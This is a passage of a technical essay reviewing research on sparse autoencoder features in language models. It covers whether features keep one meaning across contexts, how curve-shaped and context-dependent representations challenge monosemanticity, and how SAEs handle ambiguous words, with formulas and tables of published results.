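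Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters in a line, each active over its own range. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths help indicate the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. When the researchers replaced the model's position on the curve with that of another count, the model broke the line in a different place.

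A curve lets the model distinguish nearby counts better than a straight line would, without needing a separate dimension for each of 150 values. But no single feature represents the count. A feature for 35 to 55 is easy to describe and isn't polysemantic in the way the cat-and-car neuron is. Yet the end of its range doesn't mark a boundary between two concepts, and its strength alone doesn't show whether the count is below or above its peak. Gurnee and colleagues say that breaking a curve into features adds a "complexity tax" to the explanation, and that describing the curve directly can reduce it.

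Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B for temperature, age, colour and years. In principle, an SAE could represent a curve in three dimensions with three features that are always active together. The five types of SAE they tested instead spread each curve over a larger, partly redundant set of features, most of which responded to only part of the curve. On the curve for years, some features tracked the decade, while others each responded to years ending in a particular digit.

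A feature for years ending in 3 is quite coherent, even though it responds to ten separate years in a century, but it gives only a narrow view of how the model represents dates. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should interpret groups of features. They tested ways to find these groups by looking at which features tend to activate together or exclude one another. They recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. They warn that the method is unreliable when a feature belongs to several groups.

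### What the target can absorb

Most of the gradedness that linguists and psychologists have found is compatible with monosemanticity. A unit can respond more strongly to poker than to chess, or respond less and less as a color shifts from red to orange, and still stand for one concept. The inputs don't all have to share a cue, as long as the network uses the unit for a single category. Only a definition of "one concept" that required a shared property or a sharp boundary would exclude these units, and it would also exclude the meanings of many ordinary words.

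Overlapping senses are harder to judge, because whether a unit for "fresh" that responds to both recent news and clean air stands for one concept depends on how finely we divide senses, as with any polysemous word. Having different activation ranges is consistent with monosemanticity if the ranges are values of one quantity, but not if the network uses them for unrelated purposes.

Monosemanticity can't accommodate a variable that needs several directions if it also requires each direction to represent a whole concept. For weekdays, a researcher may be able to keep that requirement by counting each day as a concept. The character count has no such natural divisions, so anyone who wants one unit for it has to treat the whole curve as the unit.

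## Context-driven extension: whether a unit keeps one meaning across contexts

"Tuesday" names the same day in a novel as in a bus timetable, but many words are less stable because people also use them for things that no list of senses includes. A language model has to adapt to these uses, and its units would be hard to interpret if their meanings changed along with those of the words.

### Meanings that no list contains

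In "She began the book", the verb needs an activity, but the noun names a thing. Readers supply the missing activity, a process linguists call coercion. They usually assume that she began reading the book, or writing it if she is a novelist. Pustejovsky's entry for "book" covers both readings because it records what a book is for and how it is created. But if she restores old manuscripts, she probably began repairing the book, and no entry could list everything that someone might begin to do to one.

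Speakers also narrow or loosen a word's meaning to suit the occasion. Someone who says "I'm not drinking tonight" usually means alcohol, and a diner who complains that a steak is raw usually means that it is undercooked. In *Thoughts and Utterances* (2002), the linguist Robyn Carston argued that hearers build a new, temporary concept in such cases, and she treated many metaphors the same way. On her account, "lock" in "his heart is a lock without any key" would express a concept broad enough to include some hearts.

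That example comes from Li's *On Polysemy* (2020), which describes how new uses become established senses. Li thinks that context adjusts a word's meaning all the time. When similar adjustments recur often enough, speakers remember them as a cluster, which Li considers a sense. The "lock" on a computer file was once a new use of the word and is now an ordinary sense.

Models can also partly predict new uses of a word that aren't on a list of its senses. In *Word Sense Extension* (2023), Lei Yu and Yang Xu split each ambiguous word into two artificial words, one for each sense, and tested whether a model could predict that one might take on the other's meaning. Predictions improved when they adapted the model's vectors to "chaining", the idea that a new use attaches to similar existing ones.

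### Contextualists and minimalists

Philosophers disagree about how far such adjustment goes. In an example from Charles Travis, someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true when said to a photographer who wants something green for a picture, but false when said to a botanist who is asking about the species.

Contextualists such as François Recanati hold that any word can change its contribution in this way. Recanati calls this kind of change "modulation" and distinguishes it from "saturation", in which a word's meaning requires context to fill something in. The word "I" needs saturation because its rule is to refer to whoever is speaking. Nothing in the meaning of "green" seems to require deciding whether paint counts, so that adjustment is modulation. Radical contextualists go further and argue that a word's standing meaning helps determine what someone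 says but is never itself part of it.

Minimalists, including Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, reply that every sentence has a literal meaning built from the fixed meanings of its words, even if speakers often communicate something else. Cappelen and Lepore argue that people couldn't communicate at all if radical contextualism were true. Li argues that polysemy is a problem for minimalism. "Cup" means the container in "I broke my cup" and the contents in "I finished my cup", and a minimalist has to say which meaning is fixed. The minimalist could list both as separate meanings of "cup", but that wouldn't help with a word that keeps gaining uses.

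### From a fixed vector to a contextual one

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks which side the design of language models supports. Today's leading models are transformers, which start with a fixed vector for each word and use self-attention to adapt it to the surrounding text.

In one round of self-attention, the model computes three new vectors from each word's current one, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much the second word affects the first. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weights and the result for word $i$ are

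$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad x_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose values have two coordinates, one for geology and one for music. "Rock" has the value $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, "cliff" has $(1,\ 0)$ and "band" has $(0,\ 1)$. In "the band played rock", suppose "rock" puts a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on "band". The result is $(0.3,\ 0.7)$, mostly music. In "the cliff was solid rock", the same weights on "rock" and "cliff" give $(0.7,\ 0.3)$, mostly geology. Real models repeat this many times with different sets of queries, keys and values. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets in each, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 sets in each.

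Grindrod argues that this design is contextualist, because context changes practically every word's vector and training alone determines how. The change counts as modulation because nothing in the word's own vector has to trigger it. But the process also needs a fixed starting vector, which Grindrod treats as the word's standing meaning. This vector has the same number of dimensions as the contextual one, and similar words have similar fixed vectors. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike". Grindrod concludes that transformers conflict with the radical claim that standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what someone says.

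On polysemy, the account combines two theories that Trott and Bergen treated as rivals. A word has a core meaning, which context modifies, and the modified meanings vary continuously within a region of space, much as in Elman's account. The account fits minimalism only partly, because minimalists also want each *sentence* to have a fixed meaning. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is about London, and it is unclear where in the model the sentence's constant meaning would be.

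Grindrod acknowledges that the argument depends on two substantial assumptions. The first is that a vector summarising how a word occurs in text can represent the word's meaning. The second is that language models actually interpret sentences, and that their contextual vectors hold the interpretation. Grindrod allows a weaker alternative to the second assumption, that a model only shows how interpretation *could* work.

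Even with these assumptions, the starting vector may not be a meaning. Its sharing a format with the contextual vectors is weak evidence, since a list of 768 numbers could also record the brightness of 768 pixels. Grindrod's evidence about neighbours is stronger, but it shows only that the vector carries information about meaning. A library's shelf mark also carries information about a book, by placing it near similar books, without being the book's meaning.

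The problem is worse for "rock". The neighbours of its starting vector in BERT include "stone", "boulder", "pop" and "punk", so the vector lies between two unrelated meanings and matches neither. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive, but suggests that the vector might encode the word's ambiguity. If it does, it seems closer to a set of clues about possible meanings than to a meaning that context adjusts. Many rarer words don't have a starting vector of their own, because models split them into several tokens.

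### Moving vectors and fixed directions

Grindrod's account concerns the vector for a *word*, which can change across contexts while each *direction* keeps the single meaning that monosemanticity requires. In the example of "rock", the word's vector moved from $(0.3,\ 0.7)$ to $(0.7,\ 0.3)$, but the first coordinate stood for geology and the second for music in both contexts, so contextualism could be true of every word in English without any unit changing its meaning.

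An SAE can describe coercion in the same way. In "began the book", the features for "book" and "reading" might both be active on the last word. If the sentence were about a restorer, the active features might be "book" and "repairing" instead. A concept that nobody has used before would then be a new combination of old features, each with its usual meaning. Monosemanticity is at risk only if a feature such as "repairing" means different things in different contexts.

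*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding a compatible adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active on the noun. If a noun's features were a list of properties, the adjective should extend the list without removing anything, because a ripe tomato is still a tomato. The features that remain may still mean what they did before, but a label such as "tomato" is too broad for a feature that switches off at "ripe tomato".

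*PolySAE* (2026) lets features interact, so two features together can contribute something that neither contributes alone. For example, it separates "investing" in the financial sense from other words ending in "-ing" by combining the ending with features related to markets. An ordinary SAE might need a separate feature for each such context. Only 292,361 of about 50 million feature pairs, roughly 0.6%, interacted to a non-negligible degree. If interactions were everywhere, it would be hard to say what any feature contributes by itself.

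### Whether features keep their labels

Researchers usually label a unit by looking at text that activates it, so the label may hold only for that kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) described neurons that seemed to encode one simple concept in one dataset and followed a different pattern in another. Differences between the datasets could produce such a change even if the unit kept one meaning. For example, a unit for meat would look like a unit for chicken in a dataset that mentioned no other meat.

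SAE features have passed some demanding tests of whether a unit keeps one meaning across contexts. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet found features that also responded to images of the things they responded to in text. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to flaws in code. The researchers call these observations very preliminary.

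Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, without any label, and asked it for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, and most scored well. But among the 1,347 easiest to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

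The quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. People who compared them with the originals rated as "indistinguishable" 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature and 83% of those that did. The results may still make SAEs look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that needed more than a short snippet of context, and these seem the most likely to depend on context.

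Some failures are due to the label rather than the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature labeled "web development instructions" that did not respond at all to new text written from that label and turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. Another, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both look like narrow features with labels that are too broad.

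Low sensitivity also differs from a change of meaning. A smoke alarm that misses half of all fires still means "smoke" whenever it sounds. To show that a feature's meaning changes, researchers would need to find that it stands for something else when it does respond.

### Whether features keep their effects

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that features get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in, which is close to Lewis Smith's adaptation of Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. If so, researchers should check whether a feature's effects stay the same across contexts, and the evidence on effects is less favourable. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched Gemma 2 and 3 for features that help with translation between many languages. Twenty-two features passed a strict test based on when they were active, but only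 one had robust effects when the researchers intervened on it.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. Each removal gives a vector of changes. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are these vectors scaled to length 1, their agreement is the average similarity between pairs:

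$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

A feature would score 1 if it always made "France" more likely and did nothing else, and about 0 if it made a different, unrelated word more likely in each context.

A study examined three SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. One group of features helped the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects that shared a single direction. About 19% showed some simpler pattern, usually involving several directions, and most showed no pattern that the method could identify.

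Another group of features was active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similar features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. Counting a feature once for each task it served gives 239 cases, but only three had effects in a single direction.

This variation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer a model by adding one feature, but it doesn't show that the features change their meaning. A copying feature should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another, just as the word "I" refers to different people by the same rule. In Recanati's terms, the variation could be saturation, with context filling a slot that the feature's role leaves open. Even a feature for France should promote "France" after "Paris is in" and "French" after "people in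 Paris speak". Measuring effects on individual words will miss what these cases have in common.

The results for countries are also hard to interpret because the selection method picked out 12,900 features from just one SAE. Probably not all of them represent facts about countries, so some of the disorder may come from features with only a marginal role.

### A direction that flips

The most striking evidence of change comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with correct and incorrect answers, and trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the model's representations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They then inserted a conversation before the questions and checked whether the direction still separated them.

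When the prompt said that it was "opposite day", the direction scored incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. The direction might just have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new direction separated true from false answers in both.

The new direction still flipped in longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and call itself a god, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones. On basic science questions, true answers mostly still scored higher. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores for that topic shifted back and forth as it switched roles. Science fiction stories had much less effect. In a separate experiment,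 pushing activations along a direction sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a text, as SAE users normally do. That warning is justified, but a single description of the direction, "true according to the character the model is playing", may fit most of these results. Someone playing opposite day still knows the truth, a believer in chakras can accept ordinary physics, and an author doesn't have to believe their own story. On this reading, the direction's meaning never changed and "factual" was the wrong label. The direction would still be unreliable as a lie detector, because it would track what is true according to the character.

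The experiments don't show which of these readings is correct. They covered only a few conversations, and the directions came from classifiers trained on labels, not from an SAE. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't establish that the model uses the directions that flipped.

### Dictionaries that take context into account

An ordinary SAE decomposes each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SAE's training objective in effect assumes that the concepts at one position are independent of those at others. But in practice, the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation.

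Their alternative divides each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{novel},t} .$$

Only the novel part has to be sparse. On web text, the method's reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as the best ordinary SAE's. The method did better on sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while ordinary SAE features followed the misleading one. The predictable part also grouped a story's words by event, while the SAEs mostly grouped them by vocabulary.

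This supports the view that ordinary SAEs miss much of what context contributes. It gives less support to monosemanticity, because the success came from the predictable part, which can use many directions at once. People could label the features from the novel part, but those features behaved much like an ordinary SAE's.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept the list of sparse features but changed how they are trained. They reserved 20% of the features for information that persists across tokens, and trained these to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different ones on unrelated texts. Classifiers then identified a passage's topic much more accurately from the resulting features than from those of ordinary SAEs, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that such SAEs still learn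 to reconstruct one token at a time, which favours superficial features, and proposes training on longer chunks of text instead.

A feature that stays active throughout a passage about genetics is easier to use than one that turns on and off from word to word. But the training rewards only steady activity within a passage, not a consistent meaning across passages, so a feature could stay active through every passage on genetics and every passage on tax law.

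### What would show that a unit has no context-free meaning

A unit can have different effects in different contexts without context extending its meaning. It may follow a single rule, as "I" does by referring to whoever is speaking. It may also have several unrelated effects. A unit that promoted food words in recipes and closing brackets in code would be polysemantic in the ordinary way, with two meanings that a researcher could list.

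A better test would be whether a description of the unit works in new contexts. Researchers could measure the unit's effects in half of a varied set of contexts, write the best description they can, and use it to predict the effects in the other half. They would also need to hold the other active features steady, so that they don't mistake a change in those features for a change in this unit.

| What predicts the unit's effects in new kinds of context | What the unit is |
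|---|---|
| One variable or rule | Monosemantic |
| A short list of unrelated variables or rules | Polysemantic |
| Nothing found so far, though its effects are reliable within each kind of context | A candidate for having no context-free meaning |

The last result could never be conclusive, because someone might later find a rule that everyone had missed. "True according to the character" may be such a rule for the direction that flipped. But if researchers kept having to write new descriptions of many important units for each new kind of text, a fixed list of labels would be the wrong way to describe a network, however carefully they chose the list's level of detail.

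## What sparse autoencoders do with ambiguous words

An ambiguous word is a good test of SAE features because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. A feature that responds equally to "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers may be mixing two meanings, or it may represent the word itself. Two studies have tested SAEs directly on ambiguous words, and their results seem to conflict on whether larger dictionaries help.

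### Comparing the strongest features

Minegishi and colleagues built their test, PS-Eval, from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the rest. For example, a sentence about the space between someone's teeth is paired with one about the space where astronauts go (a different sense) and, separately, with one about an open space in the jungle (the same sense).

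For each sentence, they find the feature that responds most strongly to the word. Ideally, two sentences would have the same strongest feature exactly when the word has the same sense in both. For a publicly available SAE trained on GPT-2 small, the published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | 523 | 345 |
| Different strongest features | 33 | 211 |

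The SAE correctly classifies 94% of the same-sense pairs (recall) but only 38% of the different-sense pairs (specificity). Its overall accuracy is 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Public SAEs for two other models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, scored 51% and 52%.

Any one of these scores can mislead. If the strongest feature were random, two sentences would almost never share it, so specificity would be nearly perfect even though the features carried no information about meaning. Accuracy would still be 50%. It would also be 50% if every pair shared its strongest feature, but that SAE would do surprisingly well on another common score, F1:

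$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Precision, the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that also have the same sense, would be 0.5 here. Recall would be 1, so F1 would be 0.67.

That figure helps in comparing types of SAE. Minegishi and colleagues tried two popular alternatives to ReLU: JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. Both can improve the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. But in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, ReLU had the best F1, at 0.76. The JumpReLU variant they tabulated reached 0.67, and TopK reached at most 0.66.

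They conclude that better reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee features that separate meanings. That seems right. JumpReLU's recall was above 0.99 and its precision 0.50, so both members of almost every pair must have had the same strongest feature, which makes its result even worse than it looks. However, none of these SAEs was very sparse. The ReLU version used an average of 531 features for an activation with only 768 dimensions, so the ranking might be different for SAEs that use a few dozen.

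PS-Eval also depends on the dictionary dividing senses correctly. A clearing in the jungle and a gap between teeth are arguably different enough to need separate features, but an SAE that separated them would lose a point.

The strongest feature may not concern the word's meaning, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. They looked at which tokens the strongest features make more likely. For "space", one feature promoted "flight" and "gravity", and the other "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top two tokens were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics". That feature seems to reflect the word's spelling.

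### Word form against meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much a shared word form contributes to similar activations, compared with a shared meaning. They used four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" by a river |
| **Different words** | "bank" for money and a synonym | "bank" for money and an unrelated word |

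The sentences came from a collection in which people had labelled each word with its WordNet sense. The study covered 407 nouns and verbs and nine language models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa measured the cosine similarity between the neurons' activations on the two words. In every model, activations were more similar when the same word was used in two different senses than when two different words shared a sense.

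They summarise the difference with a "lexical contribution ratio":

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word}} - S_{\text{same sense}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}} ,$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity for pairs that share only the word, only the sense, both or neither. Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity of an unrelated pair, sharing a sense adds $s$, and sharing both adds $w + s$. The ratio is then $(w - s)/(w + s)$, which is 0 if the word and the sense matter equally and 1 if only the word matters.

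For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the sense, and the ratio was 0.45. This ratio is the difference between the word effect $w$ and the sense effect $s$, 0.041, divided by their sum. The sum is therefore about 0.091, with $w$ about 0.066 and $s$ about 0.025, so word form accounts for nearly three quarters of the combined effect.

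This calculation probably understates the role of meaning. Few synonyms are exact, and people tend to use them in somewhat different contexts, so they differ in more than spelling. It also assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction of less than 0.04 in every model, but even that could matter when the whole range is 0.091.

They also kept only pairs of senses that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. Their results therefore have little bearing on close senses, such as painting a portrait and painting road stripes. (Senses can be far apart in the hierarchy and still be related, since WordNet classes animals as living things and meat as food.)

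Ait Hou and Hwa argue that researchers have mistaken some responses to word form for superposition. When they applied standard measures of polysemanticity to their sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron contained the same word. A neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than storing two unrelated concepts to save space.

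### Features that don't distinguish the senses

Ait Hou and Hwa then tested public SAEs. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it "sense-blind" if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer.

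This sounds like a failure, but a well-organised dictionary could produce the same result. Suppose that an SAE has one feature for the word "bank", one for finance and one for rivers:

| Sentence | "Bank" | Finance | Rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a loan | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| About a flood | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The finance and river features separate the two senses perfectly, but the word feature is sense-blind. It is one of three active features, so the sense-blind rate is 33%. PS-Eval would also count this pair as an error, because the word feature is the strongest in both sentences. If its value fell from 5 to 2, PS-Eval would count the pair as a success, but the sense-blind rate would still be 33%.

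The rate is also uncertain because each sense had only about ten sentences. Roughly a quarter of features that don't distinguish the senses would have averages that differ by more than the cutoff of half a standard deviation just by chance. Chance would also put some features that do distinguish the senses below the cutoff.

Being sense-blind also doesn't show that a feature stands for a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 in an SAE for GPT-2, which is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Its automatic label describes it as responding to intensifying words for sound or scale, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form. The label clearly doesn't fit, but a detector of the word "foot" shouldn't respond to "church". A feature this general might track something that most nouns and verbs share, or it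 might have no simple description.

Ait Hou and Hwa used a better test of word form for neurons, looking for those that respond consistently to one word and much less to others, without using sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these "form detectors" were sense-blind and only 0.1% strongly favoured one sense. Applying the same test to SAE features would separate the features for "foot" from features like 5132.

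### What a feature for "bank" stands for

A feature that responds to "bank" in every sense, and to nothing else, is monosemantic if it is taken to represent the word's form, but ambiguous as to its meaning, like the hypothetical unit for "chicken". Whether it counts as a success depends on whether a researcher wants the unit to represent the form or the meaning. Representing the form is useful because a language model may need to spell the word, rhyme it with "tank" or copy it from earlier in a text. But suppressing this feature to stop a model writing about finance would also affect what it writes about rivers.

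Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) explain in *Tokenized SAEs* why SAEs learn so many features for word forms. Common words appear far more often in the training data than any particular context does, and a word's activation depends heavily on which word it is. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its reconstruction error by devoting features to common words. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

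Their solution is to store a fixed vector $t_w$ for each token $w$ and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + t_w + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The features then only have to describe what the context adds. In a blind comparison of 20 features from each SAE, the average complexity rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 for TopK SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't test ambiguous words, but the same idea could keep the form of "bank" out of the features that should represent its meanings.

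How common word-form features appear to be depends heavily on how they are defined. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature only if a complete word dominated its 20 strongest activations and the strongest activation was well above the next. Only 364 features met both conditions across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer.

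They also tested whether models use such features. Removing one reliably lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. But with one family of SAEs, the word returned to nearly its previous rank at least 96% of the time. A feature for a word form can therefore be largely redundant in one SAE but not in another.

SAE features also carry information that goes beyond particular words. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a classifier using a small set of features identified parts of speech with 88% accuracy, compared with 54% in a control with random labels.

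### Removing and editing neurons

If some neurons represent a word's form and others its sense, removing them should have different effects. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 on 53 words by replacing the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
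|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B mattered mostly for sense B, as expected. The result for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed perplexity even more, though in the opposite direction.

As a group, sense-blind neurons may still carry some information about a word's sense. On a separate set of 20 nouns, a classifier identified the correct sense 83.6% of the time from sense-blind neurons and 89.8% from selective ones. Some of the 83.6% may come from guessing each word's most common sense, but a classifier can also combine small differences across many neurons.

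Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to edit what GPT-2 predicts for one sense of a word without disturbing the other. They used ROME, which changes a fact in a model by altering the model's weights. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while editing only sense-blind neurons lowered it to 0.512. The improvement is statistically reliable but small, so distinguishing the two kinds of neurons has so far been of limited practical help for editing.

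### Where in a model the senses separate

A model has to combine a word with its context before it can represent the right sense, so we expect the senses to separate after the first few layers. Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity in GPT-2 small began to rise around layer 6 of 12. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio for the same model fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form mattered less relative to meaning.

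Minegishi and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on different parts of layer 4. The SAE trained on the output of attention, which brings in information from other words, had higher specificity than the others but a lower F1. Its strongest feature often differed between senses, but it was worse at giving the same feature to the same sense. Attention may therefore separate contexts in general, not just senses. This could also partly explain why specificity rises in later layers.

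In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three models without using SAEs. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, the typical cosine distance between two uses of a word was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers, but the model's next-word predictions grew further apart throughout. The pattern was similar for unrelated meanings, such as those of "bank", and related ones, such as the animal and computer senses of "mouse".

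The late activations still determined what the models predicted. When Scott and colleagues moved a late activation from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the activation came from. So two activations can be separated by a small cosine distance and still differ in a way the model uses, as may have happened with "lamb" in BERT.

Some of this may not be evidence about senses, because these three models process text from left to right, so the activation on a word can't reflect anything that comes later. In "The bank of the river was muddy", one of Scott and colleagues' examples, "bank" comes before "river". Any difference in activation between this use of "bank" and a financial one must come from the words before it, which barely hint at its sense.

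The same problem affects most of the models in Ait Hou and Hwa's study. A feature may seem to fail to distinguish senses only because the clue comes after the ambiguous word. BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once, reached a lower minimum ratio than GPT-2 (0.21 compared with 0.29). This fits the explanation, although the two models differ in other ways. A fairer test would use only sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word.

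### Features that separate the senses

Other studies show that sparse features can distinguish senses, but often only in groups. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that models use to score possible next tokens. "Bug" has one such vector. The SAE rewrites it as a sum that includes features for insects and for software faults, much as Arora and colleagues decomposed the vector for "tie". The context determines how much each feature adds to the score for "bug".

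For 20 ambiguous words, He and colleagues chose the eight features that best distinguished each sense in a set of training sentences. In new sentences, the group with the largest total contribution identified the right sense 89.9% of the time in the model Qwen3.5-2B. Shuffling the training labels reduced this to 40.8%, while a classifier that used the whole activation reached 95.8%. Eight features per sense therefore carried most of the information needed to tell the senses apart. But finding those features required sense labels, and the result doesn't show that any single feature stands for a sense.

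A feature can also separate two uses of a word without representing either meaning. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, compared literal and slang uses of the same words in English, Hebrew and Russian, such as "fire" for flames and for something excellent. For each language, they ranked the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B by how much more often they were active on slang than on literal uses. Nine features in one layer and ten in another were in the top 100 for all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged less than one feature and never exceeded seven.

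Strengthening or weakening the shared features changed how formal the model's writing was, even in six other languages, so they seem to represent informality rather than excellence or flames. If one of them were the strongest feature for the slang use of "fire", PS-Eval would count it as a success at separating the senses. The feature would help tell the two uses apart, but labelling it "excellent" would be wrong.

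### Whether larger dictionaries help

Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with dictionary size, up to a point. They describe size by an expansion ratio, the number of features divided by the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations:

| Expansion ratio | Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
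| 32 | 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 128 | 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

In layer 4, accuracy stopped rising at a ratio of 64. They take this as a sign that there is a best size in practice, though in layer 6 accuracy was still rising at 128.

Ait Hou and Hwa, by contrast, found almost no difference between GPT-2 SAEs with about 32,000 features and those with about 128,000. In layer 5, 24.1% of active features were sense-blind in the smaller SAE and 25.7% in the larger. The larger SAE did slightly worse in four of the five layers they tested and slightly better in the last.

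These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the improvement in PS-Eval came from enlarging very small dictionaries, and Ait Hou and Hwa's smaller dictionary already had an expansion ratio of about 43. Over the range where the two studies overlap, PS-Eval's accuracy changed little too.

They also measure different things. PS-Eval uses only the strongest feature, while Ait Hou and Hwa count the share of all active features that are sense-blind. If a larger dictionary replaced each of the three features in the "bank" example with two narrower ones, two of the six active features would be sense-blind, so the share would still be 33%. But if the two sense-blind features were each weaker than the original one, a finance or river feature might become the strongest, which would improve the PS-Eval score.

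Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger dictionaries separated labelled categories, such as parts of speech and news topics, better. On a scale from 0 to 1, their score for parts of speech was 0.34 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. But a unit that responds to only one category gets a perfect score even if it hardly ever fires, so if larger dictionaries contain more rare features, that may explain some of the gain. An SAE can also separate nouns from verbs without separating two senses of the same noun.

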